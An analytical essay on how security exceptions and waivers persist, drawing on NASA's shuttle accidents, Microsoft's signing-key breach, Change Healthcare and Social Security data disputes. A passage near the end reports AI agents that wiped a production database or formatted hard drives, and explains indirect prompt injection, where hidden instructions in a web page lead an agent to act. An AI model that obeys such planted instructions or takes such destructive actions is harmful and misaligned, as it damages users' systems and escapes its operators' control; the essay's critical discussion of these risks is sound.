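The average renewal rate at first expiry is 59 per cent. With that rate, the formula would predict a register of 293 exceptions, less than half the real number. The rate also rises with age. The organisation renews 89 per cent of exceptions that have already been renewed five times, because nearly all the ordinary delays have ended by then and the machines remain. No individual exception has become harder to end. A mixture like this could explain why maintainers removed Sigma exclusions early or not at all, even if silenced alarms played no part.

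Allowing only one renewal would reduce this register from 672 exceptions to about 191, mostly by ending exceptions for obsolete machines that cannot be patched. If those machines keep running, the register will shrink but the company's security will stay the same.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each exception has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the way in for an attacker in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that attackers exploit at least one of n exceptions is then:

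1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each exception independently carries a 0.1 per cent risk a year, the chance that at least one goes wrong in a year is 2 per cent for 20 exceptions, 21 per cent for 240 and 45 per cent for 600. The head of security may have been right to accept each 0.1 per cent risk, but nobody decided to accept a combined risk of 45 per cent. Renewal also increases the risk from each exception, from 0.05 per cent over six months to about 0.25 per cent over the mean life of 30 months.

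The calculation fails if the exceptions share a cause. Suppose all 600 depend on the same firewall, and an attacker who gets past it can exploit every one of them. The yearly chance of an incident is only 0.1 per cent, but it would involve all 600. If they fall into 30 separate groups of 20, the chance is about 3 per cent and each incident involves 20. The expected number of exploited exceptions is 0.6 a year in every case, so managers cannot tell from that average whether to prepare for frequent small incidents or a rare disaster.

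A shared cause can also make the original estimates wrong. Suppose 60 of the exceptions are for the same missing patch, and somebody publishes a tool for attacking the flaw. If the tool raises the yearly chance of attackers exploiting each exception from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance that they exploit at least one of the 60 rises from 6 to 45 per cent, even if the attacks remain independent. The company has granted no new exceptions, and the existing forms still list the chance for each as 0.1 per cent.

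Attackers can combine exceptions. Someone who gets into a finance server exempted from patching might find a password there that works on another system exempted from multi-factor authentication. An analyst who assessed each request separately would have had no reason to consider the two together.

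## Is this the normalization of deviance?

Writers on security sometimes describe a lasting exception as "normalization of deviance". The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term for how a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own standard. She was studying NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with boosters that its engineers knew to be flawed. The term fits exceptions that people keep renewing because nothing has gone wrong so far, but not the many that nobody remembers. NASA had both renewed and forgotten exceptions, and they needed different remedies.

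### Vaughan's theory

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments to keep hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night, gas got past the rings in a joint of the right booster. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, summarises her reconstruction of NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. She drew on interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, and found the same sequence again and again:

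1. A booster comes back with damage that nobody predicted, and the engineers treat it as an increased risk.
2. They analyse the damage, find a cause peculiar to that flight, fix it, and calculate that the joint can tolerate what happened.
3. Engineers and managers together classify the joint as an "Acceptable Risk" and recommend the next launch.
4. The next flights land safely. When new damage appears, the engineers judge it against the earlier analysis, which now has successful flights behind it.

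Each round slightly increased the damage NASA would accept. The engineers expected some damage because the shuttle was a new design and they had to repair it after every flight. Grounding it for long tests would have cost money and disrupted the schedule. Senior reviewers could have intervened, but the shuttle had 60 million parts, so they relied on the booster engineers to tell them what mattered.

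Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". But when she studied the three most controversial alleged rule violations, she concluded that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. For example, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that the official investigators mistook NASA's formal waiver process for a reckless "waiving" of requirements.

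The departures that Vaughan studied went through a formal procedure, with forms, analyses and signatures. Many people who use the term "normalization of deviance" leave this out, but it is the part most relevant to security exceptions. Vaughan argues that following the procedure made matters worse, because it made engineers more confident in their assessments.

### How much a safe landing proves

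Success is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. NASA had 24 safe shuttle flights in a row before the Challenger disaster. If each flight had a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would be 0.95²⁴, or 29 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk, it would be 8 per cent. So 24 safe flights make a very high risk unlikely, but they cannot distinguish a risk of one in 20 from a risk of one in 1,000.

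A flight that lands safely can also produce evidence of danger. Early in 1985, engineers forecast that hot gas would erode the O-rings in one kind of booster joint by at most 0.070 inches on the first ring and 0.004 inches on the second. On a flight that April, which landed safely, the erosion was 0.171 and 0.032 inches. That was more than twice the forecast maximum for the first ring and eight times the maximum for the second, so the engineers did not understand the joint as well as they thought.

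The same arithmetic applies to the finance server. If leaving it unpatched carried a 5 per cent chance of a break-in each year, there would still be a 77 per cent chance of five years without one. The head of security also has less evidence than NASA did. NASA recovered its boosters and could measure the rings, but a server that attackers have probed, or even entered, may look exactly like one they have never found.

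### The waiver for the booster joint

NASA rated shuttle parts by what would happen if they failed. Criticality 1 meant a failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. Criticality 1R meant the same, except that a backup would have to fail too. In November 1980, NASA rated the booster joint 1R, because the second O-ring was supposed to seal the joint if the first did not.

The entry's text contradicted its rating. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, pointed out that the entry said nobody could verify the backup once pressure in the motor reached about 40 per cent of its maximum. At that point the joint bent open and the second ring lost compression. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had warned of this in 1977 and called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Arnold Aldrich, who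 managed the shuttle programme at the time of the accident, told the Commission that he would have read the 1980 wording as Criticality 1.

After further tests in 1982, managers at Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup, and on 17 December they changed the rating to 1. The joint now openly failed NASA's fail-safe design requirement, so the shuttle could fly only with a waiver.

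Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle programme manager, obtained written agreement from some offices at the Johnson Space Center. He then approved the new rating based on a telephone conversation with Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project. According to the Rogers Commission, he did not convene the Program Requirements Control Board before doing so. His approval allowed the waiver request to go to the top level of shuttle management, where L. Michael Weeks approved it on 28 March 1983.

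A phone call seems a casual way to handle a part whose failure could kill a crew. A meeting might have raised objections, but it might equally have led more people to sign the same analysis. The new rating was at least more accurate than the old one, since it reflected the joint's lack of a reliable backup.

The Rogers Commission found that, despite that admission, most of the problem reports from Marshall and from Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, still listed the joint as 1R. Marshall's director of quality assurance could not explain why. One tracking system still had the old rating on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. Jesse Moore, the senior official responsible for space flight, apparently did not know, or had forgotten, that the joint lacked a backup. So even in the standard example of normalization, some of the trouble came from out-of-date records.

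The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), an official report on the later shuttle accident, says the joint rose to Criticality 1 and was later "demoted" to 1R. The Rogers Commission is more reliable here, because it reproduced the December 1982 entry and found that the rating had stayed at 1 ever since. The apparent downgrade came from a failure to update forms, not from a decision to lower the rating.

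### Did the managers know?

The rival explanation is that NASA's managers understood the danger and accepted it to keep to the schedule. The shuttle programme depended partly on income from launching commercial satellites, so more flights meant more money. The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers conferred privately and then recommended launching.

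*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's view as being that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Most of the dispute is about which of these is true. If the managers knew, they were gambling with other people's lives, but if they only should have known, they may have been doing just what Vaughan describes.

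Some of the evidence fits poorly with Vaughan's account. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly sent his vice-president a memo, *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, in which he criticised the "mistakenly accepted position" of flying without fear of failure while engineers worked on a solution. He warned that if the damage seen that April occurred in a joint between segments, the outcome would be a "jump ball". Anyone who read the memo would have known that not all the engineers thought the joint was safe.

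Marshall also imposed a launch constraint on the next six flights and told nobody outside Marshall. A launch constraint is a formal notice that a problem is serious enough to justify not launching. A written procedure required project offices to report such constraints to the next level of management, so Marshall appears to have broken a rule. But the Commission also found that NASA's reporting requirements were scattered across many documents, with little agreement about which ones applied, so people at Marshall may have broken the rule while following the requirements as they understood them.

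The pattern of damage had also become clearer. The Commission counted one case of damage to the O-rings between segments in the first nine flights, but found it on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth. Vaughan writes that most launches had no booster anomalies, which made each anomaly look random. That may be true of the whole record, but by 1985 flights without damage were no longer the norm.

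Other evidence supports Vaughan. According to her, all but one of the Thiokol engineers left the meeting on the eve of the launch expecting further damage but not a catastrophe. They had the data to show that damage was worse in cold weather, but nobody plotted it that evening. Two investigators who were not engineers plotted it after the accident.

The stakes also make it hard to believe that the managers knowingly accepted a high risk of disaster to protect the schedule. The accident grounded the shuttle for 32 months. The engineers' proposed minimum temperature of 53 degrees Fahrenheit would have delayed this and other winter launches, but even a season of delays would have set the schedule back far less. A manager who cared only about the schedule and believed that disaster was likely should have waited, so the managers must have thought the risk was small, whatever their reasons.

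Vaughan thinks the schedule influenced what people considered reasonable before they consciously weighed anything. This is plausible but difficult to test, because a manager who deliberately played down a risk and one who had sincerely come to see it as small would leave much the same memos. Her account explains the early acceptance of damage very well, but it is less convincing for the second half of 1985, when explicit warnings had reached people with the power to act on them.

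Vaughan acknowledges that some wrongdoing is calculated. She cites the Ford executives who weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto against the price of the expected deaths. She also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed any careful weighing of costs and benefits.

### Foam and the loss of Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint and then flew 87 missions without a major accident. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and breached the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), superheated air entered through the breach when the shuttle returned on 1 February and melted the wing's structure from the inside, again killing all seven people aboard.

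The shuttle's designers had not meant the tank to shed foam, but pieces had damaged the heat-resistant tiles on earlier flights, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. It labeled new foam strikes "in-family", meaning that the problem was within its past experience. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the problem a lower status than they had given earlier strikes of that kind, then postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

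The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had normalized the foam as it had once normalized the O-rings. The foam is a clearer case in one respect, because investigators found no trail of increasingly worried memos like the one before Challenger. But the board had consulted Vaughan and relied on her book. Because its members already found her theory persuasive when they applied it, their conclusion supports the theory less than an independent finding would.

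The record of safe flights should have given NASA little reassurance. Even if each flight carried a 1 per cent risk of disaster, there would be a 42 per cent chance of 87 safe flights in a row.

### Counting the shuttle's waivers

Columbia's loss drew attention to how many waivers NASA had accumulated. An independent team had already raised the subject after an engine malfunction on a 1999 flight. In its 2000 report, the team criticised the systems for tracking problems and waivers, and warned that the number of waivers and the way NASA approved them made the accepted risks "invisible" to the managers who decided on launches. In 1988, a committee had found no consistent criteria for approving or rejecting waivers, and thought the written justifications tended towards proving the design safe.

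The accident board published the most careful figures. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, a report for the newspaper Florida Today, gives others. They count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 5,396 | All entries on the Critical Items List in 2003 | Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
| 4,222 | Entries rated Criticality 1 or 1R | Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
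| 3,233 | Entries rated 1 or 1R that had waivers | Columbia Accident Investigation Board |
| 1,672 | Waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems when Columbia launched | Florida Today's own count |
| Nearly 6,000 | Waivers of any engineering or safety requirement, before NASA's review | Shuttle officials, in Kelly |
| About 500 | Waivers left after the review, in June 2005 | Shuttle officials, in Kelly |

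NASA cut nearly 6,000 waivers of all kinds to 500, so it would be wrong to report that it cut 3,233 dangerous waivers to 500. Kelly notes that not all of the 500 concerned the most critical systems, and that NASA could not yet say how many did.

NASA's own rules were partly responsible for the large number of waivers. As the Rogers Commission explained, every part that failed the fail-safe requirement needed a waiver, however well engineers understood it and however unlikely it was to break. Many spacecraft parts have no practical backup. The number of waivers therefore depends on the design and how finely it is divided into parts, and a single type of problem could produce hundreds. The rule may also explain why 989 of the 4,222 entries had no waiver, since parts rated 1R have a backup and may have met the requirement.

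The board itself treated the growing number of critical items and waivers as a sign that risk had increased. The objection applies to that inference, because two shuttles with the same number of waivers could differ greatly in how dangerous they were.

The age of the waivers is more revealing. NASA had left more than 36 per cent of the 3,233, or about 1,160, unreviewed for ten years. An old waiver for a sound part does no harm, but nobody had checked these against the new information from a decade of flights about how the parts behaved.

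NASA's two-year review then found thousands of waivers for parts that no longer flew, systems that engineers had since redesigned, or procedures that missions no longer needed. Others were duplicates. The obsolete waivers resemble the leftover comments in Python projects that no longer silenced any warning. Removing them gave managers a list short enough to read. But deleting a waiver for a part that no longer flies doesn't make any flight safer, even though Kelly's article opens with the announcement that the shuttles would fly with "90 percent fewer known problems".

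### Normalized or forgotten?

The waivers for parts that no longer flew had been left in the files, and nobody had normalized them. Normalizing a departure requires people to see it, think about it and conclude that it is acceptable. Engineers did this with the O-rings and the foam, both of which they discussed repeatedly.

The finance server's exception could persist with or without normalization of deviance. If the head of security renews it every 30 days, and by the fourth renewal the form reads "no incidents to date, risk low", he is normalizing the missing patch. If the exception instead lapses in January and the server stays on the hold list because no one remembers it, he has not normalized the missing patch, because he has formed no opinion about it.

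A third possibility is that people know about an exception and still think it dangerous, but cannot afford to end it. An embassy waiting for money to strengthen its walls may be in this position. Calling that normalization would suggest that its staff have stopped worrying, which may be unfair to them.

From outside, all three look alike, since each leaves an old exception in force. An investigator could tell them apart in several ways:

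- **Reading the renewals.** A normalized exception has a history of decisions, and the later ones cite the lack of incidents as a reason. A forgotten exception has no entries after the first, or has identical ones that somebody copied forward.
- **Asking the staff.** People who have normalized an exception can describe it and say why it is fine. People who have forgotten it are surprised to hear of it.
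- **Checking whether the limits moved.** NASA accepted more damage over time. If a company first allows a 30-day delay, then 90 days, then several missing patches at once, and explains each step by the success of the last, it is probably normalizing. A forgotten exception can also come to cover more machines, but by accident.
- **Reminding people.** A company could pick half of its old exceptions at random and tell the owners exactly what each one permits. If they promptly close most of them, the main problem was forgetting. If they defend them, the company should look at their reasons.

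The last test would take little effort and give the clearest answer, though some owners will defend an exception because they still need it. None of the studies of software exclusions or access reviews ran such a test. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran attribute lasting exclusions to the silenced alarm, which is a form of forgetting. The power grid is harder to classify. Its regulators know about the exceptions, but NERC cites the absence of harm to reliability as reassurance, which is the kind of evidence that misled NASA.

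The diagnosis matters because a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. An expiry date or a reminder does little about a normalized exception, because the people who receive it have already decided that the exception is acceptable. NASA's formal review before every launch was a strong reminder, yet the reviewers kept approving the O-rings and the foam. If Vaughan is right about the effect of following procedure, more renewals could even strengthen the belief that an exception is acceptable.

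People can resist normalization by deciding in advance what would change their minds. When the head of security first grants the exception, he could write that he will refuse to renew it if attackers start using the flaw against other companies, or if the firewall blocks even one attempt to reach the server from an unexpected computer. He would then find it harder to treat a near miss as proof that the firewall works. Asking for evidence that another month is safe also helps. Before both shuttle accidents, managers instead asked worried engineers to prove there was danger, and the engineers lacked the data to do it.

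After Columbia, NASA received advice suited to each problem. The review of old waivers addressed forgetting, but it could not have saved Columbia by itself, because managers knew about the foam and had discussed it only months earlier. For the normalized risks, the accident board recommended an independent technical authority that would have no responsibility for the schedule or budget and would be the only body able to grant waivers of technical standards. That authority would waste its experts' time if most of the waivers it reviewed were for parts that are not flown.

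### The term in security and AI

Recent writers apply Vaughan's term more loosely. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reported on a 2026 conference talk about Columbia by John Saiz, a former chief technologist at NASA's Johnson Space Center. For readers in cybersecurity and law, it listed three examples that it claimed "map precisely" onto the normalization of deviance: a control that lapses without consequence, a warning that never gets past middle management and a late order to preserve documents. These examples don't match the term precisely. A control can lapse because nobody noticed, and the stalled warning is closer to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, the way an organisation's divisions keep people from learning what others know. Either could contribute to normalization, but neither shows that anyone came to accept a known departure.

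The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a stronger case about AI in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He is concerned with agents, AI systems that can take actions such as running commands or changing files. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them may carry them out. Rehberger argues that designers should therefore treat the language model's output as untrusted and check it before anything acts on it. He sees companies dropping such checks, or human supervision, because "it worked last time".

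This matches much of Vaughan's sequence. There have been visible warnings, including published attacks and agents that wiped a production database or formatted hard drives. There is commercial pressure, and people treat past success as evidence of safety. Rehberger also describes "temporary" shortcuts that gradually become the baseline.

Rehberger's cases differ from Vaughan's in other ways. Vaughan studied a group that departed from its own standard, and she had the internal records to show how its members reasoned, whereas Rehberger judges companies from outside, by a standard he thinks they ought to hold. He allows that some designers may be unaware of the danger, in which case they can't have normalized it. He also writes that organisations forget why the safeguards existed, but forgetting is different from normalizing deviance. He takes many vendors' warnings that an agent may be compromised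 as a sign of drift, but a vendor that prints such a warning has at least not persuaded itself that the product is safe. It may have decided to sell the product anyway, which is closer to what the calculating manager would do.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), a short post recommending the essay, explains the idea as organisations getting away with "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". The engineers Vaughan studied relaxed their standards, but she insists that they followed the protocols. This distinction matters because a company that blames ignored rules will enforce its rules more strictly, and an agent whose permissions grew through a series of properly approved exceptions would still pass inspection.

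For now, the normalization of deviance in AI agents is a reasonable hypothesis that outsiders cannot confirm without a company's internal records. Those records would have to show, for example, that the company required a person to approve every command an agent ran, that staff logged cases of the agent misbehaving and judged each one tolerable, and that the company then let the agent run more commands unsupervised, citing the weeks without serious harm.

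## Have lapsed or forgotten exceptions led to breaches?

At least one serious breach happened partly because a company suspended a security measure and did not restore it. In 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing the secret keys behind its consumer email service, and in 2023 intruders used an old key to read US officials' email. But Microsoft does not appear to have granted a formal exception, and none of the five incidents below shows the full sequence of an approved exception lapsing and an attacker getting in because of it.

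### Microsoft's signing key

When someone signs in to an email account, the provider checks the password once and issues a token, a piece of data that its other systems accept as proof of identity. The provider signs each token with a secret number called a signing key, and the mail system checks the signature. Anyone with a copy of the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

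Providers limit this danger by rotating their keys. They start signing with a new key and later stop accepting tokens signed with the old one, which makes a stolen copy of the old key useless. But rotation can go wrong. For example, a system that has not received the new key may turn away legitimate users.

Microsoft created a consumer signing key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It missed that date because of unforeseen difficulties in strengthening its consumer key systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a group of US officials and private experts that investigated major incidents, found that Microsoft had rotated these keys infrequently and by hand, then "stopped the rotation entirely in 2021" after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had already automated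 rotation for its business customers and meant to do the same for the consumer service, but had not done so by 2023. It also had no automatic alert to tell staff how old the keys in use were.

In May 2023 Storm-0558, a group the Board links to China, began using the 2016 key to forge tokens. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June 2023, about 27 months after it was due to be retired.

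The Board sometimes writes that Microsoft "paused" key rotation and sometimes that Microsoft stopped it completely. Its account of the decision mentions no exception request, no risk acceptance and no date for resuming rotation, although the key itself had an end date.

Microsoft stopped rotating any of its consumer keys, which is better described as suspending a control than as making an exception. An exception excuses one system while the rule still applies to the others, so the excused system stands out as overdue. Microsoft's keys all aged together, so none looked unusual.

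The pause fits the earlier explanation that people fear an outage more than a breach. The outage was visible immediately, while the ageing key caused no visible trouble for two years. After discovering the intrusion, Microsoft cancelled the stolen key and replaced other signing keys between 24 June and 3 July. This suggests that the delay was partly a matter of priorities, although the work might not have been easy in 2021, since a company will risk more disruption in an emergency. The Board cited the pause as an example of Microsoft giving security too little weight.

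It is less clear whether anyone at Microsoft still remembered the key by 2023. The lack of an alert suggests people may have forgotten it, but the plan to automate rotation suggests they knew about the old keys and expected another project to deal with them.

### Would retiring the key have been enough?

The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys by hand, finished automating the process or set up alerts for old keys. That conclusion is hard to dispute for that one key, except that an alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

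Microsoft doesn't know how Storm-0558 obtained the old key, so it's unclear whether a new one would have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that the key left its secure environment by mistake and that the group found it through an engineer's account, which the group controlled between April and August 2021. The Board saw no evidence that this had happened.

If the group did steal the key in the 2021 intrusion, retiring it on time might not have helped. Microsoft had intended the 2016 key to last four or five years. A replacement issued in March 2021 would have been in use during the intrusion, so the group might have stolen that instead, and with the same lifetime it would still have been valid in May 2023. Only more frequent rotation would then have made the stolen copy useless in time. If the group stole the key before March 2021 and could not get another, retiring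 it on schedule would have been enough.

The old key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw that nobody had noticed made Microsoft's business email accept it too. The Board found that without this flaw, the intrusion would not have reached the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other business customer.

Even a careful estimate of a risk can be far too low when someone accepts it. If a Microsoft manager had filled in a risk acceptance form when key rotation stopped in 2021, the manager would have considered what a thief could do with a consumer key, but would have had no reason to include the email of government departments.

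The State Department discovered the intrusion with its own detection rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule had raised false alarms before, and the June alerts could have been normal activity, but the department investigated them. If its analysts had responded to those false alarms with a broad exclusion, as maintainers of public detection rules often do, they might have missed the intruders. The rule also relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence.

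### The engineer's laptop

The 2021 intrusion is a separate case, and nobody seems to have approved the weakness behind it. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a mobile network technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate account that worked from that device, and the group used it to enter Microsoft's network.

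The Board criticised Microsoft for failing to detect that the laptop was compromised before letting it connect. It did not describe anyone waiving a rule, so the failure seems to have been a missed check rather than an exception with an end date. Checking the laptop properly would probably have closed that route in 2021. It might also have prevented the 2023 intrusion, but only if the group stole the key that way.

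The record contains no evidence that anyone weighed the laptop's risk and accepted it, although a commentator could easily describe the laptop as an exception for newly acquired companies.

### Change Healthcare's remote-access server

On 21 February 2024 the US health company UnitedHealth Group announced that ransomware had infected its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which passes claims and payments between medical providers and insurers. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Change processed about half of all medical claims in the United States. UnitedHealth restored some services within weeks, but others were unavailable for more than two months. Patients reportedly had trouble collecting prescriptions, and some medical practices went without pay or closed.

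The attackers had first logged in to a remote-access server that did not require multi-factor authentication. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, testified to both houses of Congress on 1 May. He told the Senate that company policy was to have multi-factor authentication on externally facing systems. He told the House that some older technologies might instead have other security controls "as a compensatory factor". Senator Ron Wyden compared the two statements in a letter to federal regulators, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2024).

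Wyden inferred an "apparent decision to waive" the policy for servers running older software. The Record then reported that Witty himself had said the policy was waived for such servers. In the testimony Wyden quoted, Witty described what the company might do "in certain situations". He did not say that anyone had approved an exception for the server the attackers used, or that the server had compensating controls.

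UnitedHealth's policy may have exempted old technology in general, in which case the server complied with it. Alternatively, an official may have approved an exception for this server, perhaps years earlier, or an administrator may have failed to turn on multi-factor authentication and nobody noticed. An entry in an exception register with the server's name, an approver and a date would settle the matter. In a later letter, described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Demands Copies of Independent Audit Reports, Answers from UnitedHealth* (2024), Wyden complained that the company had still not answered his questions satisfactorily.

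Without such a record, it would be wrong to count the Change Healthcare breach as a case of a forgotten exception. There is no known end date, and nobody can say how long the gap lasted.

Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped attackers who had only a username and password, so its absence may explain how they got in. Other weaknesses help explain why the damage was so great. Wyden argued that access to one server should never have forced a company to rebuild its computer systems from scratch. UnitedHealth had not explained how the attackers gained administrators' rights or moved from that server to the rest of the network. Witty told the House that the company had restored its cloud systems within days, while older systems on its own servers took much longer.

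### The copy of Social Security records

The US Social Security Administration's case is almost the reverse. There is detailed evidence that officials considered and accepted a risk, but no confirmed breach resulting from it. The case concerns Numident, a database of everything people submit when they apply for a Social Security card, including names, dates of birth and parents' names.

The allegations come from Charles Borges, who was the agency's chief data officer. His lawyers set them out in an August 2025 letter to Congress and a federal watchdog. The letter, the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), later became a court exhibit. Borges based much of his account on internal emails and on what colleagues told him.

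On 10 June 2025, according to the disclosure, a staff member affiliated with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, asked for a cloud environment that could hold Numident data. The stated purpose was to improve the agency's data exchange. By the next day the request had changed to a test environment, and then to one where the team would have full administrative control.

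On 12 June a career official sent the chief information officer a form headed "Risk Acceptance Request". It listed four problems:

- The project had no authority to operate, the formal approval that a federal system needs.
- The developers planned to import Numident, and unauthorised access to it could have a "catastrophic impact".
- They would be able to make the system accessible to the public.
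- They could also start cloud services that the government had not approved.

The official recommended using no real data, letting the agency's infrastructure staff enforce the usual security policy, and obtaining the missing approval. The chief information officer had to sign it because the risk was so high. According to the disclosure, he had worked for DOGE at the agency since March.

Staff then split the request into two decisions. On 23 June officials approved the team's control of the environment, but wanted to understand how the agency would monitor the data before anyone moved Numident there. The disclosure alleges that another DOGE-affiliated official then approved the transfer without independent security controls. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a July authorisation that put the business need above the security risk.

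If this account is accurate, the process worked well until approval. A specialist identified the risks, proposed safeguards and sent the form to the right person. The more than 300 million people whose records were at risk had no say. The disclosure's account of the form and the June approvals mentions no end date.

The agency rejected the central allegation. Its commissioner, Bisignano (2025), wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's acting chief information security officer had found the claim of an unsecured cloud environment "unfounded". He said the location was a secured server that had historically held this data and that the agency monitored continuously. He added that the agency had followed its standard process and that nobody had accessed, leaked, hacked or shared Numident data without authorisation.

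The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Bisignano denied that the agency had a "private cloud", but the risk form, as quoted in the disclosure, concerned a "virtual private cloud", which is usually a separate section of a provider's shared cloud. According to a press report reprinted in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Borges's claim about missing oversight also concerned an earlier situation, in late June 2025, more than two months before Bisignano's letter.

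The agency could also have followed its standard process and still accepted a serious risk, since that process includes a signed risk acceptance. Similarly, if officials had authorised the team's access, it was not "unauthorised". Bisignano's letter does not mention the risk form, so it leaves open whether the agency accepted the risk its own specialist had described.

Borges was warning about what could happen. According to the same press report, he did not indicate that anyone had breached the database or used it inappropriately.

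### What has emerged since

In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected earlier statements to a court about DOGE's access to Social Security data. Democracy Forward (2026), which represents the unions and retirees suing the Social Security Administration, called the earlier statements "material misstatements". According to a letter by Senators Whitehouse and Wyden (2026), DOGE staff at the agency had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service not approved for Social Security data, without agency officials' knowledge. The agency had still not determined with certainty what the staff had shared.

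Bisignano repeated his assurance about Numident ten days before the correction. The senators argue that the correction discredits his assurances, and it is a reason to want independent checks. But the correction concerns different data sharing and does not confirm Borges's claims about the cloud copy.

The Cloudflare sharing is one of the gaps that nobody approved. Staff bypassed the agency's rule about which services could hold its data. An expiry date could not have ended the sharing, because there was no approval to expire.

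In March 2026 the agency's inspector general told Congress that the office was reviewing an anonymous complaint that a former DOGE employee may have misused data, according to NPR's *The government is investigating new claims that DOGE misused Social Security data* (2026). A whistleblower had alleged that a former DOGE engineer claimed to have kept copies of two databases, one of them Numident. The agency said that it, the former employee and the company involved had all strongly denied this. Even if the allegation is true, the copies may have come from somewhere other than the cloud environment that Borges described. On 22 July 2026 Whitehouse and Wyden were still asking whether the agency had carried out a full forensic audit.

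Borges's disclosure also alleges that in March 2025, staff gave DOGE members access to databases without the required written requests, and restored and expanded that access a day after a court order had led the agency to remove it. Three days later, the information security office revoked the access that lacked a request. A missing form is easy to notice, but the cloud environment had its forms, so checking the paperwork would not have stopped it.

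### Approved, suspended or simply missing

| Incident | Rule or plan | Did anyone approve the departure? | End date | How long it lasted | Would closing it have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's signing key | Retire the key in March 2021 | Microsoft decided to stop rotation; no formal exception described | None for the pause | About 27 months past the planned date | Probably, unless the group could have stolen a newer key |
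| Engineer's laptop | No specific rule described | No approval described | None | Until 2021 | In 2021, probably; in 2023, unknown |
| Change Healthcare's server | Multi-factor login on outward-facing systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably, for attackers with only a password |
| Copy of Numident | Authority to operate; control by infrastructure staff | Yes, according to the disclosure | None mentioned | Unknown | No harm confirmed |
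| Data shared through Cloudflare | Approved services only | No | Not applicable | Unknown | Extent of harm unknown |

Only one of the five incidents has good evidence of formal approval, and it has no confirmed breach. The worst confirmed breaches involve a suspended control and a server whose status is unknown. Most of these incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether approved exceptions are dangerous.

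Both sides in a dispute may have reasons to use "exception" or "waiver" loosely. A company sounds better saying "we had compensating controls" than "we missed it". A critic who calls something a waiver suggests that somebody knowingly took the risk, which is a more serious accusation than saying they overlooked it.

### Why breaches cannot show the average risk

These cases became public because something had gone wrong or somebody feared it would. If a server runs without multi-factor authentication for six years and is then switched off without a breach, there is no congressional hearing about it. Breach reports can therefore show that a weakness can cause harm, but not how often it does.

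In a hypothetical example with two groups of 10,000 servers, attackers breach 100 servers in each group in a year, and 20 of those 100 have an old exception.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with an old exception | 2,000 | 400 |
| Breached servers with an old exception | 20 | 20 |
| Breach rate with an old exception | 1% | 5% |
| Other servers | 8,000 | 9,600 |
| Breached servers without an old exception | 80 | 80 |
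| Breach rate without an old exception | 1% | 0.83% |

In Group A, old exceptions do not affect a server's chance of being breached. In Group B, servers with old exceptions are six times as likely to be breached as servers without them. In both groups, one breach in five involved an old exception, so a reader cannot tell the groups apart from breach reports alone. The reader must also count the servers that attackers did not breach. NASA knew how many shuttles had landed safely, but outsiders cannot count the old keys and servers that never caused trouble.

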